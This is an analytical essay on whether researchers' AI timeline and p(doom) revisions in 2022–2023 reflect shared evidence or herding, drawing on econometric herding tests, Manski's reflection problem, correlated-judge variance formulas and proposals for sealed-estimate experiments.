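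People new to the subject change their views more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the study of a Harvard audience in March 2026, compared the answers of 89 people before and after they heard Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The event lasted about an hour, and a moderator raised counterarguments.

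| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. The newcomers also gained the most confidence, after hearing mainly from one person. The experts' fall means very little because it came from only two people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also warns that people may have felt some pressure to give higher numbers after the talk, although they answered anonymously. Soares and the moderator ran the study themselves.

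If newcomers are this easy to move, social influence could have had a large effect on the field's average estimates in 2022 and 2023 without changing the minds of established researchers. Many people took up AI safety in those years and would have got their first estimates from the people they met. A newcomer with no prior opinion who adopts Kokotajlo's short timeline shortens the field's average timeline, even though nobody has revised an estimate.

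Among established researchers, the best evidence for influence within groups comes from their own accounts. Lifland attributed part of his 2024 revision to the people around him, and Cotra described pressure from friends with shorter timelines. The deference survey fits this, since most of the people who ranked highly in it belonged to the respondents' own community. None of this evidence measures how much people in the same group influence one another. The tournament and the collaboration measured how much people changed their views after arguing with people who disagreed with them, and neither included a comparison group that had talked only to people who agreed with them.

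Influence within a group evidently doesn't produce agreement on everything. Many members of the concerned group in the 2023 project came from the same professional circles, but their p(doom) estimates still ranged from 2.4% to 55% at the end, so they don't seem to have copied one another's numbers.

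## Tests that could separate shared evidence from herding

Timelines are harder to interpret than p(doom) estimates because so many of them moved the same way. Finding that people revised their timelines more when the people around them did would not be enough to show herding, because the same pattern would appear if they had all ignored one another and tried the same chatbot.

### The reflection problem

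The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

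Here are two invented sets of revisions, in years by which each person's date for AGI moved closer after a release.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No influence:** from own study | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| From colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Published revision | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| **Influence:** from own study | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
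| From colleagues | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Published revision | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

In the first set, all five study the new model and ignore one another. In the second, their own study of the model justifies only half as large a change on average, but each person also adds half of the group's average revision. An outsider who sees only the published revisions sees the same five numbers in both sets.

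Many other combinations would produce the same average. If *E* is the average change that people's own study justifies, *R* is the average published revision and β is the fraction of *R* that each person adds, then:

*R* = *E* + β*R*, so *R* = *E* / (1 − β)

An average revision of ten years could come from evidence that alone would shift estimates by ten years, with no influence among researchers, or from evidence that would shift them by one year, with a β of 0.9.

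A statistician might collect revisions from many research groups and fit a line that predicts each person's revision from their group's average. The slope will be 1 whether or not colleagues influenced each other, because if one group's average revision is six years larger than another's, its members revised by six more years on average. Manski (1991) warns that an unwary researcher could get a slope close to 1 and conclude that people follow their group. Leaving each person out of the average that predicts their own revision removes this arithmetic effect, but two groups that saw different demonstrations would still revise by different amounts even if nobody influenced anyone else.

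*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) concludes that nobody can infer influence from behaviour without knowing which group each person pays attention to. Even then, the evidence people see must differ between groups, so that there are differences to learn from, and within groups, because otherwise its effect looks the same as influence. With GPT-4, the evidence barely differed between groups, since researchers everywhere saw the same model in the same week.

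Looking at who moved first doesn't separate shared evidence from herding either. Someone who takes two months to study GPT-4 will seem to be following a colleague who studied it in a day. Manski complains that some studies assume people copy their contemporaries and others assume a delay of years or a generation, usually with no evidence for either. He concludes that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted.

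### How economists look for herding

Financial economists have studied this problem for decades because investors often buy and sell together. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, distinguish intentional herding, in which investors copy one another, from "spurious herding", in which people who face similar decisions with similar information act alike. For example, investors may all sell shares when interest rates rise, without noticing that others are selling. Shared evidence can move AGI forecasts together in the same way.

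Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest allowing for public news and then checking whether people still act alike, though they warn that it may be impossible to separate imitation from a shared response to news. Several studies they review count how many more investment funds trade a share in the same direction than would if each decided independently. The excess was only about three funds in every hundred, and even that could come from funds reading the same announcements. Economists can compare thousands of shares with different news, but AGI forecasters all had the same news in March 2023, so it is much harder to work out how their forecasts would have changed without it.

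Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test that uses outcomes instead. Suppose the average published forecast of a company's earnings, known as the consensus, is $1.00 a share. An analyst privately expects $1.20 and thinks the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower. If she publishes $1.20, her forecast has an even chance of being too high. If she moves towards the consensus and publishes $1.10, it will probably be too low. An analyst who privately expects $0.80 but publishes $0.90 will probably be too high. The test therefore combines two shares:

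*S* = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that prove too high + share of forecasts below it that prove too low)

*S* is about one half when forecasts are honest, lower when analysts herd, and higher when they exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

The test also works when analysts share information or all make the same mistake. Suppose an unexpected boom raises every company's earnings, so that only 30% of the forecasts above the consensus prove too high, but 70% of those below it prove too low. *S* is still one half. Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite of herding. The analysts they studied published forecasts too far from the consensus in the direction of their own information, apparently on purpose.

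Other professional forecasters aren't always as independent as the analysts. *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) found that forecasters in most industrial economies exaggerated their differences but tended to herd when uncertainty was high. The arrival of AGI is highly uncertain, so the analysts' independence may be a poor guide to how AI forecasters behave.

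Analysts may herd when they recommend shares. According to *Do Analysts Herd?*, share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer, which suggests that investors expect analysts to follow one another. Such herding would fit cascade theory, because a recommendation usually takes only a few values, such as "buy" or "sell".

### What researchers can test without outcomes

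Nobody knows yet when AGI will arrive, so a test for herding that needs only forecast revisions would be convenient. One such test is whether people above the consensus later lower their forecasts and people below it raise theirs. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, tried this on forecasts of nine currencies made between 1995 and 2024. They found apparent herding in 86% of cases when they used the current consensus, but only 44% when they used an earlier one that forecasters could more plausibly have seen.

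A test based on the forecasters' eventual errors gave a very different result. It showed neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, exaggeration in about 31% and herding in about 18%. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that the revision-based results should be treated with caution and that forecasters differ mostly because of different views and noise. Noise can easily look like herding. If someone gives an unusually late date for AGI because she is feeling gloomy about research budgets, her next answer will probably be closer to the average even if she has never seen the average.

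A trader herds when she trades against her own private information. Economists can't observe that information, so Cipriani and Guarino (2012), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, modelled how traders get it. On some days in their model, news about a company reaches some traders, and each gets an imperfect indication of whether it is good or bad. The dealer who sets the price doesn't know whether there is any news, so he raises the price only slowly when many people buy. A trader whose own information is slightly bad may then think the share is worth more than its price, and buy it.

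Cipriani and Guarino fitted this model to the sequence of trades in Ashland, an American company, during 1995. They estimated that on days with news, an average of 2% of informed traders bought against their own information and 4% sold against it. The price with herding differed from the price without it by an average of 4% of the share's expected value. This method can be used without later checking who was right, but it requires a long, ordered record of decisions and a believable model of what people knew, and neither exists for AI timelines.

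Tests based on forecast errors, including *S*, need outcomes, so researchers can't yet run them on AGI or p(doom). They could run them on AI milestones whose outcomes are known, such as the short-term questions from the 2022 persuasion tournament. They would need many of these questions, because forecasters can all miss in the same direction on any one of them. For example, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. If every forecaster in 2022 had expected a later date, all the dates later than the consensus would have been too late and none of those earlier than it would have been too early. *S* would then be ½ × (100% + 0%), or one half, whether or not the forecasters had copied one another.

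### Six tests of the 2022–2023 shift

The surveys, forecasting platforms and personal accounts allow six rough tests of why the estimates moved together. Three of the tests can't separate shared evidence from herding, even with better data of the same kind.

| Test | Shared evidence predicts | Herding predicts | What happened | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Estimates move after releases | Estimates move after prominent people speak | Metaculus dates fell steeply before ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023 | Partly |
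| Change in spread | Any change, or none | Usually a narrower spread | Risk estimates stayed far apart, while some timelines converged | **No** |
| Weakly connected groups | They move alike | They move differently, unless they follow the same people | Several groups shortened their timelines, but at different times and by different amounts | Partly |
| Later reversal | None without new evidence | Easy reversal after a cascade, but not after double counting | Dates stayed well below their early-2022 levels | **No** |
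| Same people moving | Yes | Yes | Several individuals moved, but the large surveys drew new samples | **No** |
| Stated reasons | Specific and varied | Vague, borrowed or about other people's views | Mostly specific and varied, with some admitted influence | Weakly |

The public warnings and open letters of 2023, a popular explanation, can't have caused the 2022 fall in Metaculus forecasts because they came after it. The fall followed PaLM, Gato and other releases, but worried posts appeared on LessWrong in the same weeks as some of those releases, so forecasters could have been reacting to the releases or to the posts.

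Causes are also hard to separate in spring 2023. The letter calling for a pause came out eight days after GPT-4, and anyone who revised an estimate that month had probably heard about both. The statement on extinction of 30 May is a better test because it came eleven weeks after GPT-4. A jump in Metaculus forecasts in the first days of June, without any comparable release, would suggest that people were responding to the signatories. Metaculus stores its forecasts by the day, so researchers with access to them could check.

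### Why a narrower spread proves little

Shared evidence can bring estimates closer together, just as herding can. Suppose three people expect to wait 10, 20 and 40 years for AGI, and each separately halves their estimate after seeing a new model. They now expect to wait 5, 10 and 20 years, so the gap between the longest and shortest waits has shrunk from 30 years to 15. Halving is realistic, since the expected wait on the harder Metaculus question roughly halved twice within about a year.

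Comparing ratios avoids this problem. In 2021 Lifland expected to wait about five times as long as Kokotajlo (39 years against 8), and by April 2025 only about twice as long (6 years against 3). Lifland's expected wait therefore shrank by a larger proportion than Kokotajlo's. Lifland says that other people influenced him, but he had also expected slower progress, so he had more reason to revise his forecast when AI advanced quickly. We can't tell from their convergence how much each factor contributed.

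Herding can also leave the spread unchanged. If everyone takes ten years off their timeline because Hinton did, the gaps between their timelines stay the same. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a similar limitation in tests of whether share returns bunch together in turbulent markets. Those tests can't detect a herd that moves all prices in the same direction.

A more sophisticated version looks at how the spread changes with the number of forecasters. In the model behind *Do financial analysts herd*, the spread narrows as more people make forecasts if and only if forecasters have an incentive to agree. *Do financial analysts herd* used a natural experiment and found strong evidence of such an incentive among analysts, which conflicts with the result of Bernhardt and colleagues. The test requires the number of forecasters to change for reasons unconnected with the news. The number on Metaculus's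 easier AGI question more than doubled between April 2022 and spring 2023, but many of the new forecasters probably came because of the news.

The wide spread of p(doom) estimates is more informative. In December 2024 the middle half of AI researchers' answers still ranged from 1% to 25%, so the researchers can't all have settled on one figure. They might still have influenced one another a little, or split into several groups that each followed different leaders.

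### Groups with little contact

If people who rarely talk to one another revise their estimates in the same way, shared evidence becomes a more likely explanation. The best example is the thirteen-year shift in the AI Impacts surveys. Most respondents weren't safety researchers. In 2023, most thought that other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely from misunderstanding AI research, so they had little reason to adopt safety researchers' timelines out of respect.

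The October 2023 respondents also had little opportunity to copy one another, because they couldn't see each other's answers. Bikhchandani and Sharma make the same point about investors, who can't imitate trades they can't observe. The most relevant published average was from the 2022 survey, which put high-level machine intelligence in about 2059, and copying it would have kept the forecast where it was. Respondents could still have heard earlier dates from colleagues or from Hinton in the news, but private conversations are unlikely to be the main reason thousands of authors at six venues moved their forecasts by thirteen years on average.

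However, Metaculus users shortened their timelines well before AI Impacts respondents did, although both groups could have seen PaLM and Gato by the summer of 2022. Metaculus users may follow AI news more closely than the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed, who typically know one part of the field well. Or they may have moved sooner because many of them read the same forums. Differences in who answered could also have contributed.

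The AI Impacts surveys show no sign that a common shock moved p(doom) estimates between 2022 and 2023. If some safety researchers raised their estimates a lot, they must have drawn different conclusions from the same releases than the survey respondents did, seen other evidence or influenced one another. But no repeated survey shows that safety researchers' estimates rose on average, so there may be no general rise to explain.

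Partly overlapping groups could make this test much stronger. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem is a special case, and that economists can solve it when people care about several groups. For example, two conference authors might see the same AI research, but only one of them also reads LessWrong. If timelines on LessWrong shorten and only the LessWrong reader's timelines shorten too, influence is a better explanation than it would be if both authors had moved. It still isn't certain, because the reader may also have found arguments or test results on LessWrong that the other author missed. The test would also require data on who reads whom, which nobody has.

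### Reversals, individuals and reasons

A strict information cascade breaks easily, so a lasting shift is evidence against one. The AI Impacts and Metaculus forecasts haven't returned to their early 2022 dates, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines only briefly in 2025. A belief that rested on two or three people's early guesses would probably have collapsed during that year's setbacks.

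That doesn't rule out other kinds of herding. People who count the same evidence repeatedly become more confident over time, so their mistakes can last. Herds can also be right. In a study that Bikhchandani and Sharma review, the economist Russ Wermers found that shares funds had bought together did better over the next six months than shares they had sold together. He suggested that herding might have helped prices reflect new information sooner. AI's rapid progress since 2023 could likewise have confirmed estimates that some people had copied. And if people had separately overreacted to the same chatbot, their estimates could have reversed without any herding.

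Changes in who was giving estimates can't be the whole explanation, since Cotra, Barnett, Lifland, Hinton and Bengio all changed their own. But both shared evidence and herding would produce such changes. Even a complete panel of safety researchers from 2021 to 2024 couldn't separate the two (the reflection problem) unless it also recorded what evidence they had seen and whom they had listened to.

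People's stated reasons provide some of that missing information. Cotra, Barnett and Lifland gave largely different reasons, ranging from computing costs to regulation. If they had only followed a leader, we would expect vague explanations, or the same few arguments in the same words.

But the same people also said that others had influenced them. Someone can also adopt a friend's date first and then look for specific reasons to support it. The people who publish long explanations are probably those who did the most thinking of their own. Their accounts make it very unlikely that they were purely herding, but are much weaker evidence about readers who quietly changed their own numbers.

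Together, the three partly useful tests suggest that machine-learning authors changed their timelines mainly because of shared evidence, and that safety researchers changed theirs because of both evidence and influence. The tests can't show how much each contributed to the safety researchers' change.

### Sealed estimates before and after a release

An experiment could measure influence directly. Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran one with Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users could normally see everyone else's forecasts before making their own. For randomly chosen companies, the website hid those forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered a figure. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by a user who could see the others.

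The average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If the two methods were equally good, the blind average would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. In a pilot with 13 companies, users could revise their blind forecasts after seeing the others' forecasts. The blind average clearly beat the revised one in ten cases and lost in two. In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had made their own.

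The pilot also allowed Da and Huang to measure how much weight people gave to others:

weight on others = (blind forecast − revised forecast) / (blind forecast − consensus)

If a researcher's sealed date for AGI is 2050, the group's is 2040, and she revises hers to 2045, she has moved 5 of the 10 years toward the group's date and so given it a weight of 0.5. Estimize users gave the consensus a weight of about 0.53, slightly more than they gave their own forecasts.

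In a similar experiment on AI timelines, participants would first give their estimates privately to an independent organiser. AI companies often release models with little warning, so participants would need to give estimates every month to ensure there is a recent one. After a major release, the organiser would randomly split the participants in half.

| | Half that sees the figures early | Half that sees them late |
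|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Sealed estimate | Sealed estimate |
| One week after | New sealed estimate, then the group's figures | New sealed estimate |
| Three weeks after | New sealed estimate | New sealed estimate, then the group's figures |
| Five weeks after | New sealed estimate | New sealed estimate |

The change in the first week would combine the effects of the release with those of ordinary conversation and news. The comparison at three weeks would isolate the effect of seeing the group's figures, because people were randomly assigned to see them or wait. Suppose the group's median is 2040, and people who had said 2050 move to 2045 on average if they saw the figures and to 2048 if they were still waiting. The two-year move among those still waiting comes from noise, later news and conversation. Seeing the figures accounts for the other three years of the move to 2045. That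 is three-tenths of the ten-year gap between 2050 and the group's median, so the group's weight is about 0.3.

The organiser should measure how far each person moves towards the group's figure, not how much the average date changes. If one person forecasts 2030 and another forecasts 2050, both could defer heavily by moving five years towards 2040, and the average would stay the same.

The experiment would need about 100 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of two years, if individual movements towards the group's figure have a standard deviation of five years (2 × (2.8 × 5/2)² ≈ 98). Detecting an effect of one year would take almost 400 in each half. The 59 people who shared their answers at the 2026 summit would be too few, but several hundred safety researchers and machine-learning authors could be enough if the organiser also analysed the two groups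 separately.

Participants would talk to one another, and if people in the early half told friends in the late half what they had seen, the difference between the halves would shrink and the experiment would understate influence. The organiser could reduce this by assigning everyone in an office or research team to the same half, though that would require more participants. A monthly panel such as LEAP could run the experiment if it delayed publishing its results by a few weeks.

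Anonymous figures on a screen may have less influence than a conversation with a respected colleague. To test this, the organiser could add names to some of the figures, with permission, and choose at random who sees the names. If people move further towards 2030 when they know that the figure is Kokotajlo's, they are responding to who holds the view as well as to the number.

The participants should give probabilities for fixed dates as well as median years, and a separate probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives. They should also forecast some milestones whose outcomes will be known within months, such as results on particular tests. The organiser could then calculate *S* and see whether the blind or the revised forecasts were more accurate. AGI forecasts can't be checked this way yet, and people who defer sensibly about near-term test results may still defer too much about 2040.

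Each estimate should come with a list of the models the person tried, the reports and posts they read, and the people whose estimates they heard. Estimize could see which pages its users had viewed, so Da and Huang didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. Safety researchers would have to keep their own lists, preferably as they went along, and state their independent impression separately from their all-things-considered estimate. The lists would show some of what the random delay can't, such as that ten people who never saw one another's figures all relied on the same METR measurement.

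## How many independent judges a correlated group contains

Ten forecasters who all rely on the same METR measurement count as fewer than ten independent judges, even if none of them has heard another's forecast. The group's effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges whose average forecast would be as accurate as the group's.

### The variance of an average

Each judge's estimate is the truth plus an error. Suppose *n* judges are equally reliable, so their errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, they all make the same error.

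To get the variance of the average, add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between different judges, each of which is ρσ², and divide by *n*²:

variance of average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *m* independent judges has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

When *n* is large, the denominator is close to *n*ρ, so *m* approaches 1/ρ, which it can never exceed. At a correlation of 0.3, the 44 people who answered Bensinger's survey would count as about 3.2 independent judges. At 0.1, 100 people would count as about 9.2, and the 2,778 who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey would count as just under 10.

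Suppose each judge's date for AGI is typically wrong by ten years (a standard deviation of ten years). The average of 44 independent judges would typically be wrong by 1.5 years. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by 5.6 years, and asking another thousand people would reduce that only to 5.5. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied such limits in a more general model and found that they "tend to be remarkably low".

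Each new judge in a correlated group adds less than the one before. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines this problem. At a correlation of 0.3, the second judge adds about half an independent judge, the tenth adds about a twentieth, and the 44th adds almost nothing. One equally reliable outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's can raise the effective number from 3.2 to 4.2 if her estimate gets about a quarter of the total weight. In an equally weighted average of all 45 judges, she raises it only to 3.3.

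The formula also works when some pairs of judges are more alike than others, as long as ρ is the average correlation across all pairs. Forty researchers in four circles of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 within each circle and 0.1 between circles, would count as about 3.6 judges. Four people, one from each circle, would count as about 3.1. Someone with limited time to interview AI forecasters would therefore gain more from finding another circle than from interviewing more members of the same one.

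### Yes-or-no questions

Political theorists have studied the same problem in voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that this still holds when votes are correlated, as long as the average covariance between them is small enough.

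Voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Secret ballots therefore don't make votes independent in the sense Condorcet needed. In *Independent opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four meanings of independence and argue that the right one depends on how people form their opinions, including what evidence they all see.

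Suppose a large group votes on whether AGI will arrive by 2040, and the public evidence on such questions points the right way 80% of the time. Each voter has a 75% chance of being right when the evidence points the right way and a 25% chance when it misleads, so a single voter is right 65% of the time overall. A larger group does better, but "the group cannot beat the facts", as *Jury Theorems* puts it. A million voters are right almost exactly 80% of the time, because the majority follows the evidence even when it misleads.

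Kaniovski (2008) proves that enlarging a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less reliable until the jury passes a certain size. But in the model of averages above, a new judge never makes the group less accurate, because all the judges are equally reliable and equally correlated.

### Errors that move together and revisions that move together

In these formulas, ρ is the correlation between people's errors, which can be very different from the correlation between their revisions. Suppose five people expect AGI between 2052 and 2068, with an average of 2060, and after a new release each of them moves their estimate twenty years earlier. These same revisions would remove a shared error of twenty years if AGI arrives in 2040, but create one if it arrives in 2060.

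Researchers can therefore revise their estimates together even if ρ, the correlation between their errors, is low. If each person tests a new model in their own way, and the tests fail for unrelated reasons, their estimates can all move towards the truth while their errors stay independent. The correlation rises when they rely on the same imperfect evidence, because its flaws affect all their estimates.

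### Twenty judges and one demonstration

Even people who use shared evidence correctly can make their group's average worse. Twenty judges have each studied AI alone, and their estimates have independent errors with a variance of 1. The average of the twenty has a variance of 1/20, or 0.05. Then they all see the same public demonstration, which gives an estimate with an error variance of 0.25. It is four times as precise as a judge's private estimate, so each judge correctly gives it 80% of the weight and keeps 20% for her own work:

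variance for each judge = 0.8² × 0.25 + 0.2² × 1 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2

Each judge's variance has fallen from 1 to 0.2. When someone averages the twenty new estimates, the private errors largely cancel, but the demonstration's error is the same in all of them and doesn't cancel at all:

variance of new average = 0.16 + 0.04 / 20 = 0.162

By this measure, the average is now more than three times as imprecise as before. The errors have a correlation of 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8, so the twenty judges count as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent judges.

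Someone who had the twenty private estimates and the demonstration could make a much more accurate estimate by counting each once. The private estimates have a combined precision of 20 and the demonstration has a precision of 4, so the variance would be 1/24, or about 0.042. The last column of the table shows the typical error in years if a variance of 1 corresponds to a typical error of ten years.

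| | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, before | 1 | 10 years |
| Average of twenty, before | 0.05 | 2.2 years |
| The demonstration alone | 0.25 | 5 years |
| One judge, after | 0.2 | 4.5 years |
| Average of twenty, after | 0.162 | 4.0 years |
| Private estimates and demonstration, each counted once | 0.042 | 2.0 years |

In a hypothetical case, AGI will arrive in 2050 and the judges' private estimates average 2051. The demonstration slightly overstates progress and suggests 2044. Each judge moves 80% of the way towards that date, so the average falls to 2045.4. Counting each piece of evidence once would give the demonstration only a sixth of the weight (4/24), for an estimate of 2049.8.

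Nobody in this example herded, and each judge was right to trust the demonstration more than her own work. The person who averaged their answers made the mistake, because the average gave one demonstration four-fifths of the weight. Unlike in an information cascade, the judges' private information is not lost. It makes up a fifth of each estimate, so anyone who knows the weights can recover it.

An outsider could easily miss the problem because the judges now seem to agree. Their estimates used to differ by about ten years and now differ by about two. An outsider who treated the 20 judges as independent would expect their average to be wrong by less than six months (2 / √20 ≈ 0.45 years), but it is typically wrong by four years, about nine times as much.

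A better demonstration would do less damage, but with twenty judges it would improve the simple average only if it were more informative than eighteen private estimates combined. A demonstration exactly as reliable as one private estimate would raise the variance of the average to about 0.26, five times what it was before anyone saw the demonstration.

### The same problem among financial analysts

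Accounting researchers worked out this model for company earnings. In Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, each analyst combines public information of precision *h* with private information of precision *s*. For *N* equally well-informed analysts:

ρ = *h* / (*h* + *s*)

variance of average = (*h* + *s*/*N*) / (*h* + *s*)²

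Substituting *h* = 4, *s* = 1 and *N* = 20 gives the example's values of 0.8 and 0.162. In this model, analysts' forecasts differ only because of their private errors, so a narrow spread does not guarantee an accurate average, and a wider spread can accompany a more accurate one.

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, show that the average forecast gives too much weight to information that all the analysts share. They propose correcting this by adding a positive multiple of the average's latest change to the current average. If the average has just risen, the best estimate is higher still.

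Whether this correction works for AI timelines depends on what caused the change. Suppose the twenty judges had started from the demonstration, which they all knew, and then each studied AI alone. Their average would have moved from 2044 to 2045.4, and the right answer, 2049.8, would lie further in the same direction. The correction would work because the change came from new private information, which an average underweights. In the original example, the private work came first, and the average moved from 2051 to the same 2045.4, past the right answer. Because that change came from shared information, the correction would move the average even further from the right answer.

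To the extent that AI forecasters moved in 2022 and 2023 because they all saw ChatGPT and GPT-4, the second case is closer to what happened. An outsider would then have reason to adjust the group's new average to a somewhat later date, and no reason to move it even earlier by extrapolating the shift. This argument doesn't apply to revisions like Cotra's correction of her computing costs, since a group loses nothing when someone corrects an arithmetic mistake. The adjustment would also be very small if the releases were far more informative than the whole group's private knowledge, as some forecasters may well believe.

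### Counting shared evidence once

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to collect estimates before the evidence arrives. If the judges worked separately, an analyst can safely average their sealed estimates from the week before a release, then add the release as one more piece of evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers the general problem of pooling expert opinions that depend on shared information.

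If there are no earlier estimates, the organiser can ask people for their independent impressions. This removes the influence of other people's opinions but not of shared evidence, such as GPT-4's bar-exam score. She should also ask what date they would give without that score, or at least how much it changed their estimate. People probably answer such questions badly, since it is hard to imagine not knowing something. A rough answer can still help, but small errors in it matter. If the twenty judges had given the demonstration 70% of the weight and the organiser assumed 80%, she would put their average private estimate at 2054.5 instead of 2051.

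Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose a way to separate shared from private information without asking about either. Each person gives her own estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's. In the example, a judge knows that the others saw the demonstration, but her best guess about their private work comes from her own estimate. Her guess about their average will therefore be closer to the date the demonstration suggests than her own estimate is. The guesses would average 2044.3 and the estimates 2045.4, so the step from the first average to the second leads away from the shared evidence and towards the private evidence. The right answer is further in the same direction, beyond the average estimate by about four times the length of that step.

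Palley and Soll call their method pivoting. It is difficult to choose how far to move the estimate, because the right distance depends on how many judges there are and how much of their information they share. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends moving it further than the cautious version of the method does. Surveys of AI timelines could easily add the extra question, but pivoting may work poorly for p(doom). In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. If people misjudge one another for reasons unrelated to shared evidence, pivoting will move the estimate without evidence to justify the change.

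### When not to push an average towards certainty

People who combine probabilities sometimes push the average towards 0% or 100%. This can make sense when each person has a different part of the evidence. Suppose three judges start at even odds, and each finds separate evidence that makes AGI by 2040 three times as likely as not. Each says 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 27 to 1, or about 96%.

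If the three judges had instead read the same test result, the right combined estimate would still be 75%. Most real groups share only some of their evidence. For example, if a shared result doubles the odds and each judge's private evidence multiplies them by a further 1.5, all three again say 75%. Counting the shared result once gives odds of 2 × 1.5³, or 6.75 to 1, which is 87%. Three identical answers of 75% could therefore justify a combined estimate anywhere from 75% to 96%, depending on how much evidence the judges share.

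Pushing a group's p(doom) estimate further from 50% would usually lower it. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 10% into 1.2%. A change that large would need good evidence that the group's members have separate reasons for optimism, since they may all be relying on the same few arguments.

### Why one joint shift can't reveal the error correlation

Nobody can calculate the correlation of errors while the truth is unknown. Barron and colleagues give a formula that makes the difficulty plain. If *D* is the variance of the forecasts around their own average, and *SE* is the expected squared error of that average, then:

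ρ = (*SE* − *D*/*N*) / [(1 − 1/*N*)*D* + *SE*]

If twenty forecasters' dates for AGI typically differ from their average by two years, *D* is 4. We can measure *D* today, but ρ also depends on how far the average tends to be from the truth.

| Typical error of the average | ρ |
|---|---|
| 0.45 years | 0 |
| 1.4 years | 0.3 |
| 4 years | 0.8 |

The same twenty forecasts fit all three rows. Knowing that they all shifted by ten years after GPT-4's release wouldn't help us tell which row is right, for the same reason that an outsider can't tell from a shared shift whether people influenced one another.

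Even the arrival of AGI would show only whether the group was wrong this time, and a single shared miss could be bad luck. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, consider it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate systematic from random error in forecasts of a single event. They give the example of Nate Silver's 70% forecast that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016. She lost, but nobody can rerun the election to find out what, if anything, was wrong with the forecast.

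### What resolved forecasts could reveal

With many resolved questions, Satopää and colleagues can separate the effects of information, bias and noise on forecasting accuracy. In their example, a forecaster gives the probability that two coin tosses will both be heads. If she learns the result of the first toss, she changes her forecast to 0% or 50% based on real information. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, her forecasts are too high on average, which is bias. If she mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first, her forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which is noise.

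Their model also allows forecasters to be correlated. Satopää and colleagues point out that this correlation can come from shared information or shared misconceptions, and only the outcomes can show which. Forecasters who agree because they know something will usually turn out right. If they agree just as closely when they are wrong, they probably share a misconception.

They applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. A month before the questions resolved, noise accounted for roughly half of the forecasters' avoidable inaccuracy, and bias and missing information for about a quarter each. This favors averaging, because *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a companion study by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averages work almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging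 can't remove an error that everyone shares, and noise may not matter as much in forecasts about AGI as it did in forecasts about political events a month away.

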